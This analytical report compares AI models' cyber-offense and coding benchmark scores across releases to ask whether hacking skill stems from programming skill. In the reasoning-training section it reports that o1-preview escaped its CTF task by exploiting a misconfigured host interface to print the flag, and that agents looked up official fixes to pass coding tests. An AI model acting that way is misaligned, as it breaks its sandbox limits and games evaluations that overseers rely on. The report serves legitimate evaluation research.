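The general index explains Kimi K3's result better than coding scores do. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on its developer's coding tests but scored below them on ExploitBench. The general index ranks the four models with ExploitBench results in the same order as ExploitBench does. A curve relating the two, drawn through the scores of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, predicts 38% on ExploitBench for Opus 4.8, which matches its actual score, and 36% for Kimi K3, which scored 32%. This agreement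 is slightly circular because ExploitBench is one of the 59 tests in the general index. But it suggests that Kimi K3 isn't unusually bad at hacking for its general ability, and that the developer's coding scores may be the outlier. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks.

A single number describes the newest models less well. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a general ECI of 166, a Math ECI of 170 and an SWE ECI of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI, 164, but a higher SWE ECI, 167. These gaps are close to the smallest the index can measure. By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) were giving Fable 5.1 a general ECI of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, possibly because Epoch AI re-estimates every model as new results come in.

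Astra's cyber gains seem too large to be explained by its general gains. Its general ECI was 4 points above its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, which is less than four months of progress at the usual rate. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on the company's FrontierCyber test, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra's odds of success were therefore about 3.5 times Sol's. For the 4-point general gain to explain this increase, the test would need a slope of about 0.31, which is 50% steeper than ARC-AGI's. That is possible if many of the challenges are similarly difficult, but the simpler explanation is that Astra improved more at hacking than in general.

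## Whether gains arrive in the same model release

Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, another release from the same company. Gains between one company's releases are easier to compare than scores from different developers, because a company usually changes its tests and scaffold only a little from one release to the next. If hacking ability comes from programming ability, a release with a big gain in one should also have a big gain in the other.

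### Four Claude models on the same tests

Anthropic has published the longest run of matched scores in its system cards, the test reports that accompany its models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 starts the run. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 adds a second model and repeats the scores of older ones, and the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview supplies the last row of the table. The table leaves out Opus 4.7, whose cyber ability Anthropic deliberately limited. All figures are percentages.

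| Model | CyberGym (cyber) | Cybench (cyber) | SWE-bench Verified (coding) | SWE-bench Pro (coding) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 29.8 | 60 | 77.2 | – | 51.0 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 51.0 | 79 | 80.9 | 52.0 | 59.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 66.6 | 93 | 80.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 83 | 100 | 93.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |

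Anthropic changed the test conditions several times along the way:

- *CyberGym* changed least. Every model had one attempt per task, without extended thinking and at the default effort setting. Opus 4.5 originally scored 50.6%, averaged over five runs of 1,505 tasks. The later card gives it 51.0% and counts 1,507 tasks.
- *Cybench* shrank from 39 tasks to 37 and then 35, and Mythos Preview had 10 attempts per task instead of 30. Opus 4.5 scored 82% on the 39 tasks. Anthropic later found that its grader had marked some correct answers wrong, so the scores before Mythos Preview may be too low. With Mythos Preview at 100%, the size of the last step is unknown anyway.
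- *SWE-bench Verified* scores are averages of 5 runs for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview and 25 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 ran without extended thinking (it scored 80.6% with it), while the two newer models ran at maximum effort.
- *SWE-bench Pro* has 1,865 problems according to the Opus 4.5 card, but Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 731. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may therefore mix two versions of the test.
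- *Terminal-Bench 2.0* kept the same scaffold. Mythos Preview had 5 attempts per task instead of 15, and Opus 4.6 ran at a new maximum effort setting. At low effort it scored 55.1% instead of 65.4%.

Test conditions can affect a score as much as the model does. When Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench and allowed four hours per task, its score rose from 82.0% to 92.1%, a bigger gain than from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. CyberGym is the best cyber test for measuring gains between releases because its conditions barely changed.

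### The size of each step

Percentage points understate progress near the top of a scale. Mythos Preview gained 16.4 points over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym and 13.1 on SWE-bench Verified, but it failed about half as many CyberGym tasks as Opus 4.6 and about a third as many SWE-bench Verified tasks. The next table therefore also gives, in brackets, the factor by which the odds of success rose.

| Step | CyberGym | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
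|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | +21.2 (2.45) | +3.7 (1.25) | – | +8.8 (1.43) |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | +15.6 (1.92) | −0.1 (0.99) | +1.4 (1.06) | +5.6 (1.27) |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | +16.4 (2.45) | +13.1 (3.66) | +24.4 (3.06) | +16.6 (2.41) |

The releases were about two months apart, so uneven spacing doesn't explain the differences between steps.

Mythos Preview's gain on CyberGym was no larger than Opus 4.5's, despite its reputation as a leap in hacking. Its coding scores, however, rose faster than in earlier releases. One possible reason is memorization, since SWE-bench problems come from public code. Anthropic looked for copied solutions and, at its main setting, excluded 8–15% of each SWE-bench test. This reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the coding jump.

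The score changes with Opus 4.6 are hard to explain if cyber skill comes from coding skill. The odds of success on CyberGym nearly doubled, while the SWE-bench Verified score stayed flat. Higher SWE-bench Verified scores were still possible, since Mythos Preview scored 13 points higher two months later. The Terminal-Bench score did rise, but Opus 4.6's new effort setting may account for some of that gain.

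Other abilities also improved a great deal in the same release. The score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples, rose from 37.6% to 68.8%. Better reasoning could have helped with reproducing vulnerabilities without helping much with routine bug fixes. If so, a common cause would explain the gains better than coding skill would.

The first step is harder to interpret because Sonnet and Opus are different product lines, and Opus is larger and more expensive. But the two lines scored about the same on CyberGym in the next generation, with 65% for Sonnet 4.6 and 67% for Opus 4.6, so most of the 21-point step to Opus 4.5 was probably progress between releases.

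The correlation between changes in cyber and coding scores from one release to the next is of little use here. For CyberGym and SWE-bench Verified, it is −0.11 with changes measured in points and 0.63 with changes measured in log-odds. For CyberGym and Terminal-Bench, the correlations are −0.10 and 0.64. With only three observations, Fisher's standard error is infinite, so the data don't limit what the true correlation could be.

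### The newest Claude models

Anthropic reports a different set of tests for its newest models. Its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives two coding scores and two cyber scores for each of three models. In the 5.1 and 5.2 columns, the coding scores are for the public Fable with its safeguards on, and the cyber scores are for the restricted Mythos. Opus 5.5 was likewise tested with safeguards for coding and without them for cyber.

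| Test | Fable/Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable/Mythos 5.2 | Rise in odds, 5.1 to 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 32.4 | 45.5 | 49.1 | 2.01 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 1.80 |
| CyScenarioBench (cyber) | 61.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 | 2.00 |
| CVE Rediscovery (cyber) | 78.3 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 2.39 |

From 5.1 to 5.2, the odds of success roughly doubled on all four tests. This is the closest match between cyber and coding gains in the Claude series.

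Opus 5.5 scores between the other two models on every test, but its position between them varies. It has 78% of the 5.1-to-5.2 gain on FrontierCode, 44% on FrontierSWE, 40% on CyScenarioBench and 27% on CVE Rediscovery. The FrontierSWE figure is closer to the one for CyScenarioBench, a cyber test, than to the one for FrontierCode, the other coding test. A difference between cyber and coding gains therefore means little unless it is larger than the usual difference between gains on two coding tests.

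These results can't extend the earlier series because the two sets have no test in common. Mythos 5 came out between the two sets, in June 2026, but the product page lists no scores for it.

That leaves four steps. The odds of success on cyber tests at least roughly doubled at every step, while the odds on coding tests did so at only two, the steps to Mythos Preview and to 5.2. Those two large coding gains would have coincided with large cyber gains even if the skills were unrelated, because every cyber gain in the series was large. The other two steps are more informative. Cyber scores rose quickly and coding scores slowly, which shows that Anthropic's cyber scores can rise without a large coding gain, at least on these tests.

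### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's gains were even more lopsided in late 2025. The company reported that scores on CTF challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long programming jobs. The odds of success increased by a factor of 8.6.

The matching coding gain looks small. The comparison table in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 76.3% for GPT-5.1 and 77.9% for Codex-Max. These figures exclude any coding progress OpenAI made between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

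The rise on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was larger, from 47.6% to 58.1%, but Codex-Max ran in OpenAI's own scaffold. Anthropic later measured a successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, at 57.5% in the standard scaffold and 64.7% in OpenAI's. A similar benefit would account for about 7 points of Codex-Max's 10.5-point rise.

The CTF gain may also look larger than it was. The 27% and 76% may be pass@12 scores, like those for the OpenAI CTF set in Epoch AI's inventory. If so, they measure the share of tasks the model solves at least once in 12 attempts, while the SWE-bench figures measure how often it succeeds. A model that goes from never solving a puzzle to solving it one time in six would usually get full credit for that puzzle under pass@12.

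Later OpenAI models are harder to compare step by step. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on SWE-bench Pro, but there is no matching series of cyber scores. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the odds of success on Irregular's hacking challenges rose 3.5-fold, but no coding test was run on both models under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the same AISI cyber range, so its results can't be used to measure how much hacking ability improved between them.

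Only coding scores can be compared across Google's Gemini models. In Anthropic's tables, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.4 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified and 12.3 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The tables include no cyber scores for either model or for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Mythos Preview's jump in exploit development

Mythos Preview's gain on CyberGym was no bigger than its gains in coding. Its gain in exploit development was larger, and accounts for much of the model's 7-month lead over Epoch AI's cyber trend.

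*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. Opus 4.6 built working exploits for 15 of the 898 vulnerabilities and Mythos Preview for 157. The odds of success rose by a factor of 12.5, compared with 2.4 to 3.7 on the coding tests. If attacks that used a different weakness from the intended one are also counted, the totals are 36 and 226, and the factor is 8. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 bugs to run arbitrary code, and no other model in the same scaffold did so with any of them. Cheng and Lucas work at Anthropic, but ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts from that test.

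The most quoted comparison comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These counts make the new model's skill look broader than it is, because almost every success used the same two bugs. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs, and Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defenses.

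These results are the main objection to the idea that cyber skill is a byproduct of coding skill, because exploit scores rose much more than coding scores.

One answer is that an exploit requires many steps to succeed in a row. Suppose it takes ten steps, each with the same chance of success, and a single mistake ruins it. A model then needs a 66.4% chance at each step to succeed on 15 of 898 tasks, because 0.664¹⁰ is about 0.017. It needs an 84% chance to succeed on 157. The odds of success at each step rise by a factor of about 2.7 between the two, which is within the range of the coding gains. The factor is 3.0 with five steps and 2.5 with twenty, so it doesn't depend much on the number of steps.

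A search for new crashes fits this explanation, because Mythos Preview's lead over older models was larger on results that required more things to go right. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it produced, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. Each older model had a single tier 3 crash and nothing above it, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten programs.

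But a company that trained a model for exploit development, by teaching it the later stages of an attack, would also see small gains in basic crashes and large gains in complete exploits. The calculation shows only that the jump in exploits doesn't require a separate cause.

Mathematical proof writing improved as sharply as exploit development. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high school proof competition, Opus 4.6 scored 42.3% and Mythos Preview scored 97.6%. If those scores are treated as success rates, the odds rose by a factor of 55. The competition took place after Anthropic had finished collecting Mythos Preview's training data, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The competition has only six problems, and two of the three AI judges were Claude models, though the third, from Google, found no fault with 58 of the 60 solutions. Whatever made the model better at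 long mathematical arguments might well have made it better at long chains of attack steps too.

It is unclear whether Mythos Preview's score jumped at all on another exploit test. Cheng and colleagues measured how much simulated money each model could steal from twelve cryptocurrency contracts with known flaws. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. But the total had been doubling every 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, so a 75% lead equals less than three weeks of progress at that rate. With only twelve contracts, a single one holding a lot of money can change the total considerably.

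### Anthropic's explanation

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these skills, which they describe as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at fixing vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's claim is weaker than it may seem. Its wording allows for training on security-related tasks, provided that their purpose was not to teach the skills in question, whereas *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic didn't train the model on such tasks. Anthropic also doesn't single out programming as the source of the gains. If they came mostly from better reasoning and autonomy, cyber scores could rise without coding scores, as they did with Opus 4.6.

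Anthropic had given much the same explanation in November 2025, when it wrote that Opus 4.5's cyber gains were what it expected from better coding and long-horizon reasoning. It also predicted further gains, and their arrival slightly supports the explanation. Mythos Preview's large gains in mathematics and software are better evidence, because narrow security training alone would not have produced them. However, the model could have had both a general improvement and some security training.

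Outsiders can't check what the training data contained. Anthropic describes it as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The public web includes solutions to CTF puzzles, published exploits and thousands of patched vulnerabilities. Any exercises in debugging memory errors would count as ordinary software work, but they would also teach much of what an exploit developer needs to know.

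Anthropic wrote in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that it was working to improve its models' ability to detect and prevent cyberattacks. If that work continued with Mythos Preview, it could have improved the model's attack skills without anyone training for them, because repairing a weakness and exploiting it both start with finding it. Carlini and colleagues' statement would still be true, but the exploit skills would be partly a byproduct of defensive training.

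Anthropic has also kept the cause of the general jump secret. It attributes the jump to specific advances by its human researchers and says the details are too sensitive to publish, though it gave some outside reviewers more information. An advance in training models to work independently for hours would support the company's account, but a new collection of difficult debugging exercises would be harder to distinguish from security training.

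Versions of a model saved during training could provide a better test. If cyber skill follows from general ability, the versions that are best at software work should also be best at hacking. Anthropic tested several saved versions of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and reports that some did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on tests of cyber or autonomous work. This doesn't show whether the versions that led on cyber also led on software work. Publishing cyber and coding scores for a dozen saved versions of Mythos Preview would show whether the two skills rose at the same points in training. It would also give outsiders more steps to compare than all the Claude releases since Sonnet 4.5.

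## What reasoning training did to each score

Cyber and coding scores may have risen together because developers changed how they train models. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

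One common version of the training gives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then compares each reward with the average for that task. If the model succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, the average is 0.25, so the training reinforces each success with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each failure with a weight of 0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

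A developer therefore needs many tasks that the model sometimes solves and that a program can grade. Programming and hacking both provide them. A program can check a bug fix by running a test suite, and it can check a hacking challenge even more easily by comparing the submitted flag with the correct one.

Both checks can also reward a shortcut. OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024 describes a CTF task whose target server failed to start. o1-preview scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined whether six models had recovered their flags through genuine attacks. The median share of flags recovered that way was 62% on Cybench and 86% on another CTF collection. An agent can also pass coding tests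 without solving the problem if it can look up the official fix.

Reasoning training can raise a score in two ways. It can help the model make better decisions even when it answers quickly, and it teaches the model to make good use of long thinking before each action. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1, combined the two effects by comparing GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, with o1 at its maximum thinking time. Many products have an effort setting that lets the user choose how long the model thinks, and running one model at several settings isolates the second effect.

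### OpenAI's first reasoning models

OpenAI tested its early reasoning models on both CTF challenges and SWE-bench Verified. The CTF scores are the share of challenges solved within 12 attempts, and the coding scores are single-attempt success rates.

| Model | High school CTFs | Collegiate CTFs | Professional CTFs | SWE-bench Verified (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 50 | 25 | 16 | 41.3 |
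| o1 (December 2024) | 46 | 13 | 13 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 53 | 16 | 2 | 38 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 89 | 68 | 59 | 71 |

GPT-4.5 is a useful comparison because it is not a reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* reports that the model scored 2 to 7 points above GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and within about 3 points of o1-preview and o1. It slightly beat both o1 models on high school CTFs and was far behind them only on the professional challenges. The first round of reasoning training therefore seems to have helped most with the hardest cyber tasks and only a little with bug fixing.

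The professional scores are not very reliable, however. o1-preview solved 7.3% of those challenges in the September card but 16% in OpenAI's December *o1 system card* (2024), after OpenAI updated its method. Changing the method can evidently move this score by almost as much as the gap between o1 and GPT-4.5.

The large gains on both kinds of test came with o3. From o1 to o3, the odds of success rose 9- to 14-fold on the three CTF sets and 3.5-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the coding gain may come from a new scaffold, which let the model edit files and debug repeatedly. Also, the 71% on SWE-bench Verified was scored by an internal version of o3 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests.

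OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* attributes the CTF gains to better tool use and better use of long attempts. Poor tool use had held o1 back. METR judged that about 70% of o1's failures on a range of autonomous tasks were probably spurious, including some where the model failed to use its tools correctly. Learning to operate a command line would help with both CTF puzzles and bug fixes, so this explanation fits a common cause better than the idea that coding skill produced cyber skill.

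*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) compared reasoning models with GPT-4o on 14 vulnerabilities that a competition's organizers had planted in the web server Nginx. Each model saw the vulnerable code and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. After a failure, it criticized its own attempt and tried again, up to 15 times in all. GPT-4o triggered 5 of the 14, GPT-4.5 triggered 7, and o1-preview triggered 13.

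Other reasoning models did worse. o3-mini triggered 10, o1 triggered 9 and o1-mini triggered only 1, although o1-mini scores slightly above o1-preview on Epoch AI's general index. Tool use may again be part of the reason, since Ristea and Mavroudis let o1-preview answer in plain text while most other models had to submit their inputs through a tool.

A later pair of DeepSeek models shows gains on both cyber and coding tests. In CAISI's results, the May 2025 revision of the reasoning model R1 had 1.5 times the original's odds of success on CVE-Bench, 2.7 times on Cybench and 2.4 times on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI doesn't say what DeepSeek changed in training, so these results don't show whether reinforcement learning caused the gains.

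### The same model at different effort settings

The next table compares success rates for the same model at a lower and a higher effort setting.

| Model | Test | Lower effort | Higher effort | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CyberGym (cyber) | 7.7 | 22.0 | ×3.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | SWE-Test (cyber) | 25.0 | 38.3 | ×1.9 |
| Claude Opus | Reveree (cyber) | 51.7 | 44.8 | ×0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GameASG-Bench (coding) | 14.9 | 38.3 | ×3.5 |
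| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (coding) | 55.1 | 65.4 | ×1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 85.4 | 82.0 | ×0.8 |

For both cyber and coding, the effect of more thinking ranges from a slight fall in the odds to a more than threefold rise. But no model appears on both kinds of test, so the table can't show whether the models that benefit most on one also benefit most on the other.

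*Reveree* (2026), a test of reverse engineering, found that Opus scored lower at each higher setting, going from 0.517 to 0.483 to 0.448. These drops are probably noise, since the scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, which would make each drop a single challenge. OpenAI's models improved on the same test, but only at the highest setting.

The gains are uncertain too. *SWE-Test* (2026), which tests vulnerability discovery despite its name, ran GLM-5.1 60 times at each setting. The model's score rose by 13 points with feedback and 12 without, but chance could explain either rise. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to build 47 games. The model completed 7 at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum, so the gain came between low and high effort.

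In coding, some of the apparent benefit of higher effort comes from looking up answers. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Pro, whose standard setup includes project history that can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. At their highest effort settings, all eight models scored lower in the corrected setup.

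The GPT-5 result comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested four models on 300 CyberGym tasks with thinking on and then off, or at a minimum for GPT-5. Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 14 points, but raised the scores of Qwen3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 only modestly. GPT-5's advantage on CyberGym depended on this thinking. With minimal thinking, it solved 7.8% of the tasks on the full test, slightly fewer than the 9.4% solved by OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model.

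The later Claude models show the opposite pattern. Their CyberGym scores without extended thinking nearly tripled from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview, so most of that rise probably comes from better parameters. These scores don't fully exclude the effect of reasoning, because *Section 3*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, mentions a "think" tool that let the model reason between steps.

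Extra reasoning may also help with only some stages of an attack. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) ran agents built on Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extra reasoning on ten web vulnerabilities. Reasoning helped the agents find the relevant code but did little to help them trigger the flaw. Finding the relevant code is also the first step in fixing a bug, so getting better at it should raise both cyber and coding scores. Ten vulnerabilities are too few to be confident in this result.

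### Whether progress sped up after late 2024

If reasoning training drove both scores, both should have started rising faster around the time it arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures: its general index, METR's time horizon, an index of math tests and an index based on the programming test WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the following six months, then repeated this with later dates.

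Improvement sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, predicted these scores best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the general index, for example, the best non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, even though it is a programming test. Models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setup. The data also include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

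The timing fits reasoning models only roughly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up in METR's time horizon to October 2024, a month after o1-preview came out, but dates the speed-up in the general index to April 2024, five months before the release. Other changes in training might explain the earlier date, or the estimate could be off by several months. Epoch AI also points out that developers increased reinforcement learning, thinking time and the computing power spent on each answer over the same few months, so we can't tell from the trend which of these mattered.

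None of Epoch AI's four measures is a cyber measure, and the published cyber trends don't establish whether cyber progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. AISI starts its cyber trend in late 2024 because reasoning models emerged then, which assumes a new trend instead of testing for one. Epoch AI's cyber trend starts in early 2025, too late to show a change in 2024. The Lyptus study found a shorter doubling time since 2024 than since 2019, which is consistent with a speed-up but doesn't show when it began. The evidence that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models is therefore good for software but only suggestive for cyber.

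Even if coding and cyber scores began rising faster in the same month, gains in one skill may not have caused gains in the other, because developers could have started reinforcement learning on separate programming and hacking exercises at the same time.

Like S-shaped growth, a shared change of pace can leave two scores correlated even after an evaluator subtracts a straight-line trend from each. Suppose both scores rise by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for the next two, and an evaluator measures them every six months. If each score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores' deviations from their trend lines have an expected correlation of about 0.7. Fitting separate lines before and after the change would avoid this error.

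### General skill or more practice

Reasoning training could have raised both scores by building a general ability to plan, test ideas and recover from errors. OpenAI's September 2024 card supports this view. It describes planning and backtracking as long-standing bottlenecks in offensive security, and reports that o1-preview and o1-mini were better than GPT-4o at breaking tasks into parts and revising failed plans. Programmers need the same skills. Sun and colleagues found that higher effort made all eight models check their work more often on the corrected SWE-bench Pro tasks. But they did so on tasks they failed as well as those they passed, so more checking doesn't necessarily produce a better result.

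Alternatively, developers may have added practice tasks in both fields. WeirdML's steady pace fits this explanation better. A general ability to plan and test should have helped on WeirdML too, but practice with command-line tools would not, because the test doesn't provide them.

Many releases fit both explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex system card* describes a version of GPT-5.2 that is optimized for long programming jobs and also has "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities". Training on coding tasks may have improved its hacking too, or OpenAI may have included security exercises in the training.

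A developer could separate the two explanations with a causal experiment that gives copies of one model different training. One copy would get reinforcement learning on tasks outside both fields that still require planning and tool use, such as analyzing scientific data at a command line. At a fixed effort setting, that copy should improve on both cyber and coding tests if reasoning training builds a general skill, and on neither if practice in each field is what matters.

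A cheaper alternative is to publish the number of training tasks from each field and the cyber and coding scores before and after training on each batch. OpenAI's explanation of o3's cyber gains and Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview's include neither.

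## When one score moved and the other did not

Some developers have tried to change a model's hacking ability without changing its coding ability. Their results can be better evidence about causes than a correlation, especially if a developer trains two copies of the same model and leaves security material out of one copy's training data. The copies have the same size, budget and date, so none of these can explain a difference between their scores.

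If the filtered copy is worse at hacking but just as good at programming, the security material added cyber skill that coding practice doesn't supply. If both copies hack equally well, the skill came from the rest of the training. If the filtered copy keeps only part of the hacking skill, the gap between the copies shows roughly how much came from each source.

Comparing a new release with the previous one is much weaker evidence than comparing a matched pair, because a company changes many things between releases. Of the cases here, only Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has a matched pair.

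### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, shortly after it announced Mythos Preview. It wanted to test new cyber safeguards on a less capable model first. Anthropic wrote that during training it had tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them without lowering its other capabilities. It didn't describe how in the announcement.

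| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 80.8 | 87.6 | ×1.68 |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 53.4 | 64.3 | ×1.57 |
| CursorBench (coding) | 58 | 70 | ×1.69 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (coding) | 65.4 | 69.4 | ×1.20 |
| CyberGym (cyber) | 73.8 | 73.1 | ×0.97 |
| Firefox, partial exploit (cyber) | 22.8 | 45.2 | ×2.8 |
| Firefox, full exploit (cyber) | 0.8 | 1.2 | ×1.5 |

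Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all four coding tests, but its score stayed flat on CyberGym, which tests reproducing known vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%. Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.8 confirms the first figure, and the second comes from the news site gentic.news. The SWE-bench Pro scores appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, and the CursorBench scores come from a customer whom Anthropic quotes.

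If the odds of success had risen as much on CyberGym as on the coding tests, Opus 4.7 would have scored between 77% and 83%. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the missing gain.

The test's maximum doesn't explain it either, because Mythos Preview had already scored 83.1% and Opus 4.8 later scored 78.8%. Anthropic's external filters don't explain it, because Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% without them and 7.1% with them. Opus 4.7 might have learned to decline such work even without the filters, but then its scores on other attack tests should have fallen too.

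The Firefox results suggest that Anthropic didn't hold back exploit development, though it may have held back the skill that CyberGym measures. The test, which Anthropic had also run on Mythos Preview, gives half credit to an attack that gains only partial control. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, Opus 4.7 achieved partial exploits about twice as often as Opus 4.6 (45.2% versus 22.8%). The Opus 4.8 card gives a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2%, but that is still well above the figure for Opus 4.6. Full exploits were too rare to compare, at about two for one model and three for the other in 250 attempts.

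A difference in test settings could also explain the flat CyberGym score. If Anthropic ran Opus 4.7 without extended thinking, as it did with the earlier Claude models, the score would not reflect any improvement that depends on longer thinking. This could matter a lot because Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort levels and that this makes it more reliable on hard problems.

The apparent split between cyber and coding scores also depends on a 7-point revision to Opus 4.6's CyberGym score, from 66.6% in its February system card to 73.8%. Anthropic presumably retested the model under new settings, in which case 73.8% is the right figure to compare with Opus 4.7. Measured against 66.6%, however, Opus 4.7 gained 6.5 points and its odds of success rose 1.36-fold, which is within the range of the coding gains.

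Independent results also make the gap between the coding and cyber gains look smaller. CAISI didn't include Opus 4.7 in its comparison, but it tested the releases on either side. Opus 4.8 scored 2 points higher than Opus 4.6 on CTF tasks and less than 1 point higher on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished coding test. The only large gain was 8 points on the public SWE-bench Verified. Coding ability may therefore have improved less between these releases than Anthropic's public benchmarks suggest.

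Opus 4.7 is thus weak evidence that a developer can improve a model's coding while holding one cyber skill steady. To find out what effect the reduction efforts had, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without them.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic reports large cyber gains for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to its system card, the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and any cyber skill probably comes from general improvements. The card reports that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in agentic coding, operating a computer and long office tasks. It roughly matched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many of these general tests and beat them on some.

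The table shows success rates on cyber tests with the filters off. OSS-Fuzz is an Anthropic test in which the model has to find and then exploit a weakness in open-source software without being given a description of it.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any success | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80 |
| Firefox, at least a partial exploit | 68.8 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| Firefox, full exploit | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 |
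| ExploitBench, full exploit | 0.5 | 24.1 | 32.2 |
| CyScenarioBench | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 |

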